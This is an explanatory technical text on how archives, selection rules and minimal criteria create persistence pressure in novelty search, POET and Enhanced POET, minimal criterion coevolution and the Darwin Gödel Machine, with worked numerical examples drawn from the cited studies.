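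Lasting 1,000 generations is extraordinary for one solution in a DNS archive but quite short for a lineage, since it is only 25 lifetimes at an average stay of 40 generations. If departures and parents were both random, about 1 in 26 members would still be present or have descendants at the end. A filter that required lineages to last 1,000 generations would therefore pass around 39 of the archive's 1,024 members by luck.

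Dolson and colleagues therefore tie the length of the filter to population size. In a well-mixed asexual population of *N* individuals without selection, the whole population typically descends from a single original member after about 2*N* generations. Selection shortens this time considerably. In Avida, a world of self-copying programs, a filter of *N* generations was generally long enough. For the DNS archive, a filter of 1,024 lifetimes of 40 generations each would last about 41,000 generations, four times as long as Calamita and colleagues' runs.

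A longer filter would still not isolate persistence pressure. DNS protects solutions that are far from better ones, so lineages in different parts of descriptor space can coexist indefinitely, and the filter would pass them all regardless of their value to the designer. It would also not capture some of what Calamita and colleagues measured, because a solution that leaves the archive after five generations can still pass on the strength of its descendants, while one that stays for 900 generations but has no descendants can fail.

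The filter alone doesn't show whether a lasting lineage is still producing anything new, because a solution that just stays in the archive may pass every check. The toolbox's change measure therefore counts only the persistent solutions that were not among those at the previous check. An archive that had stopped changing would score zero, however long its members had lasted.

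## Novelty search favours lineages that keep changing

Unlike MAP-Elites and Dominated Novelty Search, novelty search breeds from a separate population and uses its archive only for comparison. A solution can therefore stay in the archive forever without having offspring, while a lineage in the population lasts only if its members keep doing something new.

### How novelty search works

The novelty of a solution is its average distance from the most similar behaviours found so far:

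ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σᵢ dist(*d*ₓ, *dᵢ*), summed over the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*

where *d* is a solution's descriptor. The neighbours can come from the archive or from the current population. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours in their maze.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, used one of the simplest versions of the algorithm. On their robot tasks, it worked as follows:

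1. Create a population of 100 random solutions and an empty archive.
2. Make 200 offspring by mutation, and test each one to find its descriptor.
3. Calculate the novelty of all 300 solutions, comparing them with one another and with the archive.
4. Copy some of the offspring into the archive.
5. Keep the 100 most novel of the 300 as the next population, and go back to step 2.

Researchers have used several admission rules for step 4. Lehman and Stanley archived every new solution whose novelty exceeded a threshold. Others archive the most novel offspring of each generation, or a random few. The threshold is still in use, for example in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), with the same novelty formula.

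### A record can last forever without reproducing

The threshold applies only once, when a solution is new. If the archive has no size limit, a solution that passes stays in it for the rest of the run, even if hundreds of similar ones follow. In the sum from the first section, its chance of survival is 1 at every later step, but its chance of becoming a parent is 0. A member of the population can become a parent, but only while it ranks among the most novel.

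An archived solution still affects the search because it lowers the novelty of everything near it, including its own relatives. A solution is therefore less likely to stay in the population once it is archived. Doncieux and colleagues found signs of this when they compared two admission rules. Members of the population were older when the archive took random offspring than when it took the most novel ones, and the difference was significant on two of three tasks. They attribute this to highly novel solutions, which can stay novel for longer if the archive happens not to record them.

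### Why a lineage has to keep moving

Suppose the descriptor is a single number from 0 to 100, and novelty is the average distance to the two nearest neighbours. A solution at 50 whose nearest neighbours are at 20 and 90 has a novelty of 35. It then produces three offspring, at 49, 51 and 70, which reduces its own novelty to 1. The offspring at 49 and 51 each have a novelty of 1.5, while the one at 70 has a novelty of 19.5 and is the most likely of the four to stay in the population.

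The parent has lost its place by producing near-copies of itself. If the archive records any of them, the area around 50 will stay crowded even after they leave the population. The solution at 70 now has the same problem, and its lineage will continue only if some of its offspring land elsewhere.

Novelty search favours lineages whose mutants behave differently from their parents. This is the reverse of survival of the flattest, which favours lineages whose mutants keep working as their parents did. If two robots finish equally far from the exit of a maze, the one with more varied offspring will probably have the longer-lasting lineage. Novelty search therefore creates persistence pressure on evolvability, even though the novelty formula does not measure evolvability directly. Many designers would welcome this pressure, since varied offspring help a search find new solutions.

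### Evolvability can rise without any contest of merit

In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) asked whether evolvability could increase even if no organism was better than any other. In their simplest model, an organism inherits only a position on a grid of niches and an evolvability, the chance that it moves one square in each generation. Evolvability starts at 0.05 and occasionally changes by up to 0.005, with rises and falls equally likely.

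In the first version of the model, 40,000 organisms started in the central niche and reproduced at random for 3,000 generations. Over 50 runs, the average evolvability of all organisms did not change significantly. But when Lehman and Stanley averaged evolvability within each niche and then across niches, it appeared to rise. Organisms that had become more evolvable by chance spread outwards, while less evolvable ones stayed crowded near the centre. The correlation between evolvability and distance from the starting niche was 0.735.

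The average evolvability across organisms can be much lower than the average across niches. Suppose 990 organisms share the starting niche and have an average evolvability of 0.0495, while ten others each occupy their own niche and have an evolvability of 0.10. The average is then 0.05 across organisms but 0.095 across the 11 niches.

An average over a MAP-Elites archive gives every occupied cell equal weight, because each cell holds one solution. A high average evolvability could therefore mean only that evolvable solutions have spread over more cells, without winning any more contests within them. This bias also affects reproduction. Suppose a population occupies 11 niches, with ten outlying organisms each alone in a niche and all the others sharing one. If the archive kept one organism from each niche and drew parents uniformly, the ten outlying organisms would supply, on average, 10 of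 every 11 parents.

In the second version of the model, the population could grow from a single organism. Every organism had two offspring in each generation. Each niche had room for only five organisms, and chance decided which offspring stayed if there were too many. Evolvability now rose across the whole population as well as in the per-niche average, and its correlation with distance from the start reached 0.967. These results are again averages over 50 runs, but the length of the runs is unclear because Lehman and Stanley's graph covers 1,000 generations while their methods section gives 3,000.

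Evolvable organisms gained this advantage by founding new niches. In a full niche, five parents have ten offspring for five places, so each parent leaves one survivor on average. An organism that lands alone in an empty niche has two offspring, then four grandchildren, and its descendants fill all five places in the third generation. This example ignores offspring that move to other niches. The founder gained its advantage without displacing or outperforming any rival, because it was simply more likely to reach an empty niche. Its descendants inherited much the same chance of reaching the next one.

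The advantage depends on empty niches. Lehman and Stanley say they would not expect evolvability to rise if every niche were full from the start.

They then tried both versions with simulated robots in a maze. A robot's niche was the square where it finished on a 20×20 grid, and its evolvability was the number of different squares its mutants could reach. Evolvability was no longer a number in the genome, but the values for parents and offspring still had a correlation of 0.770. In 50 runs of 250 generations, a drifting population of two million robots again had higher evolvability only when averaged per niche.

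When each niche had limited places, the average over all robots rose too, and after generation 50 it was significantly higher than in the drifting population. A whole run of this version involved about 1.1 million robots on average, fewer than a single generation of the other version.

The most informative experiment used neural networks that could grow during the search. In its control, a random number generator assigned each robot to a niche. The population still grew and places were still limited, but behaving differently no longer helped a robot reach an empty niche. Lehman and Stanley averaged the results for each version over 50 runs of 50,000 evaluations. From 2,500 evaluations onwards, evolvability was significantly higher when niches depended on behaviour, so population growth and crowding alone can't explain the difference.

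A limitation is that the same grid defined both the niches and the measure of evolvability. The experiment shows that lineages became better at spreading over that grid, which may not make them better at anything else. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot whose behaviour descriptor is the direction it faces at the end. The robot could produce every possible descriptor by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

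Evolvability can also spread because it helps in competition. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues in which bacteria had to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch.

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports two routes to evolvability in self-copying computer programs. Changes in the effects of mutations helped the programs readapt to environments they had met before, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones. Novelty search may combine founder effects with something like a changing environment, because the population makes each region less rewarding by moving into it.

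### What happens when the search has reached every region

A robot cannot keep founding niches indefinitely, because a maze has walls and an arm can push a ball only so far. Doncieux and colleagues therefore tested whether novelty search still favours evolvability after it reaches the limits of descriptor space. They used three test problems: a simple mathematical function, the hard maze, and a two-jointed arm that pushed a ball around a square arena.

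To measure evolvability, they divided descriptor space into cells, 50 for the function and 2,500 for each robot task. They generated 1,000 extra offspring from each solution on the function and 5,000 on the robot tasks. These offspring played no part in the search. They then measured reachability, the share of cells that at least one offspring reached, and uniformity, how evenly the offspring were spread over those cells.

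Doncieux and colleagues compared five selection rules over 1,000 generations, with 100 runs on the function and 20 on each robot task. The table combines the two versions of novelty search, which differed only in which offspring they archived and gave similar results.

| What the rule favours | Evolvability | Population later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (two versions) | Rose and stayed high | Young, behaving unlike their parents |
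| Distance beyond the area already explored | Sometimes rose early, then fell | Old, behaving like their parents |
| Performance on the task | Fluctuated at a lower level | Old, behaving like their parents |
| Nothing (random survival) | Fluctuated at a lower level | Replaced often, but behaving more like their parents |

Individual solutions had significantly higher reachability and uniformity under novelty search than under the other rules on all three tasks. When Doncieux and colleagues pooled the offspring of the whole population, the advantage in reachability was significant only on the two robot tasks. On the simple function, the population reached everything even with random survival.

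The second rule in the table favours solutions outside the explored area but never makes an old area attractive again. Once the population reaches the border, solutions whose offspring stay there do best, so evolvability falls. Under novelty search, by contrast, the density of solutions is never perfectly even, and each move by the population leaves some other region relatively empty. A lineage can therefore still gain by moving, even after the search has visited every region.

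Doncieux and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment by changing how novelty was scored. They ran novelty search normally for a while, saved the archive and population, and then replaced the population with random solutions. In one condition, they calculated all later novelty scores from the fixed, saved set. In the other, the archive and population continued to update as usual. Evolvability dropped sharply in both conditions after the replacement. It quickly recovered with normal updating but stayed low with the saved set, in 20 runs on each of the two robot tasks.

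Freezing the reference set turns novelty into a fixed objective. The points in descriptor space furthest from the saved behaviours never change, so a solution that reaches one of them can stay there without being outscored. The experiment is good evidence that a changing reference set causes the pressure for evolvability. It does not show how much the archive contributes, because the frozen condition also stopped comparing solutions with the current population.

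Two earlier studies, one using a two-legged walking robot and the other using mazes with narrow corridors, found that novelty search produced less evolvable solutions than search on performance. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that solutions in these tasks were too fragile. If most mutants fall over or hit a wall, few can reach another novel region, and a good parent may leave the population before it produces one that can. Search on performance would keep that parent until something better appeared, giving it more time to produce such a mutant. Doncieux and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the idea that fast turnover helps only when useful offspring are common.

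Search with low evolvability can still produce good results. In the walking experiment in *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and a search that rewarded distance 50 times each. The robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the distance search. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively.

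### Some novel solutions are not evolvable

Katona, Franks and Walker (2021) point out in *Quality Evolvability ES* that novelty search rewards evolvability only indirectly, so it can also reward solutions that happen to be novel but are not evolvable. Selecting directly for evolvability would avoid this problem. The obvious way to do so is to test many offspring of every solution, which takes a great deal of computation. Katona and colleagues built on a less computationally demanding method, which keeps a single central solution and moves it in the direction that should make its offspring more varied.

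*On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) defines a solution's sensitivity as how far its offspring's behaviours are from its own, and its evolvability as how far those behaviours are from one another. For example, a solution whose behaviour is at 0 and whose offspring are all near 50 is very sensitive but hardly evolvable. The offspring look novel when they first appear, so the search is likely to keep them, but they add only one new kind of behaviour. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that such solutions play the same role in novelty search as dead ends do in performance-based search.

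Their experiment supports a link between novelty and evolvability in most cases. It used a simulated robot arm that could pick up a block, with the block's final position as the descriptor. At each of 50 steps, a single parent had 30 offspring, one of which became the next parent. Some runs always chose the most novel offspring, some chose randomly from the most novel few, and some chose randomly from all 30. The more strongly a run favoured novelty, the higher its final evolvability, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Evolvability fell over time when the choice was entirely random.

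The same study also found no significant difference in evolvability between novelty search with an archive and without one. This comparison used only short runs with one parent at a time on one task, so the result may not apply to a full search, but it does raise the question of what the archive is for.

### Does the archive prevent backtracking?

Lehman and Stanley argued that the archive limits backtracking. Without a record of past behaviours, a population could move back and forth between regions, and each would count as novel every time. Researchers often call this cycling.

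In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) took the same view and proposed two ways to detect cycling. Both recalculate the novelty of an early generation's population in later generations. The first measure is the average ratio of later novelty to original novelty, which should be below 1. The second counts how often the old population's novelty rises clearly above the lowest value it has reached, which should almost never happen.

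On the deceptive maze, with an archive of up to 10,000 records, both measures gave the hoped-for results. Salehi and colleagues then used a larger maze and a four-legged robot, described by its position at 16 points along its path, and limited the archive to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 records. All three sizes passed the first test, but the novelty of old populations fell and then rose again, once to above its original level. Larger archives seemed to do better, though each size had only three runs. Despite these signs of cycling, every search found a solution within the first hundred generations.

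A year later, the same researchers argued in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) that the usual explanation was incomplete. They showed that an archive can cause backtracking and that backtracking can help, because a search may need to return to the same region many times before a rare mutation takes it somewhere new.

Salehi and colleagues' main example is a descriptor space shaped like a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns can be close together in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Novelty search normally measures straight-line distance, so solutions near the crowded centre look less novel than they should. In one version of the problem, mutations were also more likely to carry solutions outwards. They ran novelty search without an archive 20 times for each combination of mutation type and distance measure.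 A population of 30 covered the whole spiral in 1,000 generations only when mutations were unbiased and distance was measured along the curve. In the other cases, the search favoured the outer turns.

With an unlimited archive, the search covered the spiral even when both biases were present. As the population moved outwards, the archive filled with records of the outer turns, until solutions nearer the centre had higher novelty and the population moved back towards them. These swings outwards and inwards became smaller over time, and exploration became more balanced. An archive that compensates for a poor distance measure is useful because a designer rarely knows the true shape of descriptor space.

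The two accounts are compatible if backtracking can happen for different reasons. When an archive never loses a record, adding new ones can only lower a behaviour's novelty or leave it unchanged, ignoring changes in the current population. An old region therefore doesn't regain its former novelty, which is what the 2021 measures check for. But it can still become the most novel region if other regions have lost more novelty. A permanent archive thus discourages returns to well-sampled regions while encouraging returns to neglected ones.

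### What changes when the archive forgets

Archives of 50, 100 and 200 records failed on the spiral because they could not hold enough of the outer turns to send the population all the way back. Salehi and colleagues needed more than 1,000 records to succeed consistently, whereas Lehman and Stanley solved the hard maze in every run with a queue of 250.

An archive size that is safe on one task is a poor guide to the safe size on another. The maze is solved once one robot reaches the exit, while the spiral task requires the search to cover the whole spiral. The removal rules differed too, with the queue overwriting its oldest record and the spiral archives removing records at random. Lehman and Stanley also suggest that forgetting may do little harm if the current population can no longer reach the behaviours that the queue has dropped.

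Limiting the archive saves computing time, because finding the nearest neighbours takes longer as the archive grows. In the four-legged robot experiment, calculating novelty took almost four times as long with 6,000 records as with 2,000. Salehi and colleagues' alternative, BR-NS, stores no individual records. It uses the behaviours already found to train one neural network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. If the two outputs differ widely for a behaviour, that behaviour is probably new. On the four-legged robot, BR-NS showed fewer signs of cycling than any of the limited archives and was slightly faster than the smallest. Its coverage was slightly lower than that of the 6,000-record archive.

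Another option is to let archived solutions reproduce instead of using them only for comparison. On the spiral, choosing parents uniformly from a grid archive was too slow, because the search could return to the centre only by picking one particular cell. Salehi and colleagues greatly improved coverage by choosing parents both from the population and from archived solutions that had recently produced offspring in empty cells.

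An archive could also forget gradually, by giving records less weight as they age. Gašperov and Đurasević proposed a discount that would make recently explored regions less attractive than those visited long ago. In their experiments, however, they set the discount factor to 1, which weights old and new records equally, so they did not test whether forgetting helps.

How novel a search's results appear can depend heavily on whether they are compared with its own earlier results. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on searching for crystal structures, tested a version of its method with no mechanism for exploration, which kept proposing the same handful of chemical formulas. 99.9% of its structures were novel compared with a fixed database of known crystals, but only 0.9% were when the comparison included the search's own history. A search that used only the fixed database could keep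 rewarding the same formulas indefinitely, so the full method adds its own results to the reference set during training. It uses the fixed database for the final evaluation because a growing reference set would make scores depend on the order of the samples.

Forgetting can help in other kinds of search. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly propose changes to code and found that their edits became smaller as their sessions grew longer. When agents restarted from the same stalled solution, those without their earlier context made a median edit of 40 lines over their first ten proposals, compared with 6 lines for those that kept it. But these agents based new proposals on their memory, whereas novelty search uses its memory to avoid past behaviours, so clearing a novelty archive could lead the search back to them.

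## POET: how environments and agents enter, transfer and retire

Most of the searches described so far test every solution on the same task, so the maze or the robot limits what they can find. POET evolves the tasks as well. It keeps a list of pairs, each with an obstacle course (the environment) and a neural network (the agent) that learns to walk a simulated two-legged robot across it. An environment stays on the list until enough newer ones have arrived. An agent can be replaced much sooner, but copies of it can spread to other environments and outlast the environment where it learned to walk.

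### How environments enter and leave

A run starts with one flat course and an untrained agent. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses some for tilting or using its motors, and it loses 100 points for falling. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* counts a course as solved when the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230. Each course has a few numerical settings for stump height, gap width, stair height and number, and ground roughness. POET makes a new course by changing some of these settings.

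At every iteration, each agent trains on its own course. At regular intervals, the search also tries to add new courses:

1. Find the environments whose own agents score at least 200 on them. Only these can reproduce.
2. Draw parents from them uniformly and make 512 mutated children, each with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. Discard every child on which that agent scores below 50 or above 300. This range is the minimal criterion, which keeps out courses that are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much.
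4. Rank the remaining children by novelty, comparing each child's description with the five most similar ones among all current and past environments.
5. Starting with the most novel child, test the other agents on it, give it the best one, and check the 50–300 range again. A course that suited its parent's agent may turn out to be too easy for another.
6. Admit children until the limit for the round is reached. If there are now more than 20 active environments, remove the oldest ones along with their agents.

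The paper's main text gives a different order for step 4, with the lowest-scoring children first. That would favour difficult courses over unusual ones.

A retired environment moves to an inactive archive. Like a record in novelty search's archive, it can't have offspring, but its description can still lower the novelty scores of similar new environments for the rest of the run.

An environment can be retired whatever its score. How long it stays depends on the number of places for active environments and the rate at which new ones enter. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) used a version of POET with 20 places and admitted at most two new environments every 40 generations. If two were admitted every time, each environment would stay for 400 generations. Active environments stay longer when few children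 meet the minimal criterion.

An environment's difficulty affects how many descendants it can leave. In the original POET experiments, agents took an average of 638 iterations to solve courses that met one of three conditions (high stumps, wide gaps or very rough ground), and 2,178 to solve those that met all three. If both kinds stay for 3,000 iterations and the search tries to add courses every 150, the easier kind can be a parent in about 16 rounds after it is solved, and the harder kind in about 5.

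A course that agents learn quickly therefore has an advantage over a slower one that is equally useful to the designer. This advantage is a persistence pressure on lineages of environments. The runs still produced courses that met all three conditions despite this pressure, and the novelty ranking may partly offset it.

### How an agent can outlive its environment

At each transfer round, POET tests every agent in all the other environments, once as it is and once after a single training step in the new environment. If the best result in an environment beats the current agent's score, a copy of the agent that achieved it replaces the current agent. The original stays in its own environment.

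The table shows a hypothetical run with room for only two active environments. The numbers are the agents' scores.

| Event | A: flat | B: low stumps | C: gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent becomes good enough for A to reproduce | First gait, 220 | – | – |
| B enters with a copy of A's agent | First gait, 220 | First gait, 110 | – |
| The two agents train separately | Upright gait, 260 | Shuffle, 180 | – |
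| A's agent transfers to B | Upright gait, 260 | Upright gait, 215 | – |
| C enters and A retires | Retired | Upright gait, 215 | Upright gait, 140 |

Environment B, a child of A, enters the population because the first agent scores 110 on it. Another child of A, with higher stumps, might have been discarded because the agent scored only 20. The agent on A then develops an upright gait, while the agent on B develops a shuffle and gets stuck at 180. B can't reproduce until the upright agent transfers from A and scores 215 on it.

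When C enters, A is retired because it is the oldest, although its agent has the highest score in the table. A's upright gait survives on B and C. The shuffle that developed on B is gone, even though B is still active. If the shuffle had scored 220 on B and also done better on C, the upright gait would have disappeared with A.

If two agents score equally well on their own courses, the one that also does well on other courses is more likely to leave a lasting lineage. Designers may want such versatile agents, but an agent that merely gets lucky in one test on another course spreads in the same way.

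Transfers can also return a lineage to the environment where it started. In one of the original runs, the agent on the flat course learned to move forward while kneeling. At iteration 400, it was copied to a new course with small stumps. Kneeling made the robot stumble there, and over several hundred iterations the copy learned to stand up. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent replaced the kneeling one on the flat course. After 3,000 iterations, the kneeling gait scored 309 and the standing gait 349. Training the kneeling agent on the flat course alone for that long did not substantially change its gait.

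### How often transfers succeed and whether they help

In three runs of 25,200 iterations, there were 18,894, 19,014 and 18,798 replacement attempts, each of which compared an active environment's current agent with all the visiting agents. Visitors won 53.6%, 49.3% and 48.9% of these attempts. If the odds were the same every time, an agent would keep its place for only about two attempts on average. But many winners may have been close relatives of the agents they replaced, so these figures don't measure how quickly lineages disappeared.

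To test whether transfer was necessary, the POET team ran the search three more times without it. None of these runs solved a course that met all three conditions for difficulty. The runs with transfer also covered significantly more of the space of possible courses. The team measured coverage by sampling 1,000 random courses at each of three difficulty levels and finding the distance from each course to the nearest one that POET had created and solved.

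Another control trained an agent on a single sequence of courses that gradually became more like a chosen target. The agent had the same training budget that POET had spent on the target's whole line of ancestors, including the effect of transfers. It often solved targets that met one condition but fell well short on those that met two or three.

These results are good evidence that transfer helps the search, but weaker evidence about why, because transfer also gives incoming agents extra training steps on each course. They also don't show that the agents that spread most were the most useful. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) studies a related system called PINSKY and examines an assumption behind POET, that agents move between environments as if through a curriculum. It measures how often and when transfers happen, and how likely they are between each pair of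 level types. The same measurements in POET could show which courses tend to supply the agents that last.

Stensby and colleagues let POET evolve the robot's body as well as its controller. Each environment had a group of 192 robots instead of a single agent, and a transfer copied the whole group. On the flat course, the POET groups had more varied bodies than groups that trained only on flat ground or on a repeating cycle of five courses, possibly as a side effect of transfer.

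Stensby and colleagues suggest that varied groups may transfer more often because they are more likely to contain a robot that suits the new course. If so, variety would spread even if it brought no advantage on the original course, because each transfer duplicates the group. This would be persistence pressure on variety, but Stensby and colleagues did not compare the transfer rates of varied and uniform groups. Evolving in several environments at once could also have helped maintain the variety.

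### Enhanced POET's stricter transfer test

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, changed the transfer test because it was expensive and too easy to pass by luck. With 20 active environments, the 19 visitors to a course have 38 tests between them. Suppose all 20 agents would do equally well there, the training step makes no difference, and each score includes independent noise. The incumbent keeps its place only if its one score is the best of 39, so it loses 97% of the time to an agent that is no better. (This assumes that the search doesn't test the winner again.)

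Under the new rule, a visitor has to beat the highest of the incumbent's last five scores, first without training and then after one training step. In the same example, at least one visitor passes both tests 38% of the time. The rule also saves computation, because visitors that fail the first test don't get a training step.

On the original POET courses, the change reduced the share of incumbents replaced at each attempt from 50.4% to 22.3%. With a transfer round every 25 iterations, an agent's expected stay therefore rose from about 50 iterations to about 112. The search created and solved equally difficult and varied courses with 79.7% of the computation used before, which supports the view of Wang and colleagues that many of the earlier replacements were false positives. When they removed the training step from transfers, the search performed poorly, so some incoming agents need a little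 training before they outperform the incumbent.

The new rule may favour incumbents with erratic scores. The best of five noisy scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above an agent's true level, so if one incumbent's scores vary twice as much as another's, this margin is twice as large. The experiments didn't test for this bias. Unlike in standard MAP-Elites, any protection from a lucky score is temporary, because the score no longer counts after the agent's next five scores.

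### Comparing environments by how they rank agents

Enhanced POET also measures the novelty of environments differently. The original POET compared environments by features that people had chosen, such as stump height, so each new kind of environment would need a new measure. Enhanced POET compares how the agents rank in each environment, so it doesn't depend on hand-chosen features.

To measure how much two courses differ, the search tests all current and retired agents on each. It limits extremely low and high scores, because they show only that an agent has failed or mastered the course. It then converts each course's scores to ranks, scales the ranks from −0.5 to 0.5, and calculates the Euclidean distance between the two lists of ranks.

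Suppose three agents score 90, 150 and 280 on one course and 80, 140 and 260 on a slightly rougher one. Both courses give the agents the ranks −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the distance between the courses is zero, even though their descriptions differ. If the agents score 240, 130 and 60 on a course with stumps, their order reverses and the distance is √2 (about 1.41). The course with stumps is more novel because it rewards a different way of walking.

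Retired agents thus affect which environments enter, although they can no longer transfer to them. An agent that walks with one leg raised might be poor on flat ground but good at stepping over stumps. As long as the search keeps a record of this agent, its scores can reveal differences between environments that the active agents' scores would not.

With the original courses, this measure needed 82.4% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty. But it let Wang and colleagues use much less restricted terrain, generated by a small neural network. They then counted the environments created by each version of POET that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent so far and that an agent eventually solved. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000.

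This comparison changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer test together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues say the original POET stagnated because its set of obstacles was limited.

Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 environments of a run on all 80 courses and found specialists that did best on or near their own course. Longer stays and more varied terrain had not produced an agent that could walk everywhere. Most successful transfers were between similar environments. A lineage can therefore spread far while each copy adapts to its new course and loses some of its ability on others.

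### Reproduction by meeting a threshold

POET's minimal criterion comes from earlier research. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) describe a minimal criterion as the least an organism must do before it may reproduce. In ordinary evolutionary search, by contrast, a solution's chance of reproducing usually depends on how its score compares with others'.

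In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) applied the idea to a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. As in POET, the oldest members are removed when a population is full. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them, without a novelty archive or any measure of behaviour.

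Such a threshold ignores performance beyond the minimum, so a network that solves one maze slowly is as eligible to reproduce as one that solves ten quickly. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* points out that a network therefore has no pressure to improve on a maze it has already solved, and that mazes can become more complex only through drift. If a new maze is slightly too hard for every current network, the search discards it, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training. POET can keep such an environment because it can enter with a score of 50, and its agent then has time to train.

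A threshold can still favour some lineages over others, because their offspring have to meet it too. Suppose two networks each solve one maze, but 60% of the first network's mutants still solve a maze, compared with 20% of the second's. For the same number of attempts, the first will have three times as many offspring that can reproduce, which resembles survival of the flattest.

Easy partners could provide the same advantage. If a very easy maze is available, most of a network's mutants will meet the criterion whatever else they can do. An easy maze is also unlikely to go unsolved, and its mutated copies are likely to be easy too. Both populations could then fill up with lineages that enable each other to meet the criterion without learning anything new. The threshold allows this, but the growing complexity of the mazes shows that easy pairs did not take over completely. A weaker preference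 for easy pairs could still have slowed that growth.

Brant and Stanley (2020), in *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, added a limit on how many networks can qualify by solving the same maze. If the limit is five and 100 networks can solve an easy maze, only five can qualify through it, and the others must solve a different maze. This kept the population diverse without comparing its members' genes, which an explicit diversity rule would require. The limit should also weaken any preference for easy mazes, but the preserved diversity is not evidence that such a preference existed before.

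*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) classes the coevolution of environments and agents as not strictly adversarial, because the environment should present a challenge of suitable difficulty. In a strictly adversarial contest, where environments gain by defeating agents, an impossible maze would be the hardest to displace. Under minimal criterion coevolution, such a maze has no offspring because no network can solve it.

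## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive that keeps every working agent

POET accepts a new obstacle course only if an agent can make some progress on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies a similar minimal criterion to programs that rewrite their own code. A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and it stays there permanently. The rules therefore affect only which versions enter and how often each becomes a parent.

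The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Practical AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on coding problems.

### How a new agent gets into the archive

Each member of the archive is a coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model tools for running commands and editing files. The agent can rewrite its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps, but not the language model or the rules of the archive.

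The search starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. In most cases, pick a random benchmark task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the failure and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
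4. Test the child on ten tasks. Discard it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
5. Add every other child to the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. The better ones first go through more tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in existing Python projects, while in Polyglot they solve shorter programming exercises in several languages.

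The designers admit only agents that can edit code, because only those agents can continue the chain of self-modification. Without this rule, the search would use attempts on parents that could never produce a child. An agent that can't edit files can't solve the benchmark tasks either, so the rule mostly excludes agents that would have scored zero. By itself, the rule creates little pressure towards persistence, as long as the designer wants good coding agents.

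The rule would be a bigger drawback if the designer wanted something other than coding skill. An agent that wrote excellent poetry but had broken its own editing tool would never enter the archive. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the DGM's link between coding skill and self-modification skill a limiting assumption, and they let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

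Even for coding, the test is indirect. It checks whether an agent can edit other people's code, and the first ten SWE-bench tasks all come from one project, the web framework Django. An agent could pass and still edit its own code badly whenever it becomes a parent.

### Which agents become parents

The weight of an agent in the draw for parents is

*w* = σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

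Here *s* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *c* is the number of working children it has. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. All agents are eligible except those with a perfect score.

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

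An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them, if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it loses nearly all of that advantage over a weaker agent that still has none. The formula does not account for how good those children are. Later systems do, by choosing parents according to the success of their descendants.

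No agent's weight reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues value this because it leaves every path open if the search runs long enough. In a short run, though, many agents stay in the archive with little chance of becoming parents. For example, if the weights in an archive add up to 4, an agent that solves 20% of tasks and has one working child has only about a 21% chance of being selected at least once in the next 40 draws.

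In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues define the child count as the number of functioning children, so an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight. Suppose two agents each score 50% and have each produced nine children, but all of the first agent's children work and all of the second's are broken. The first agent's weight has dropped to 0.05 while the second's is still 0.50, so the next draw is ten times as likely to pick the second agent.

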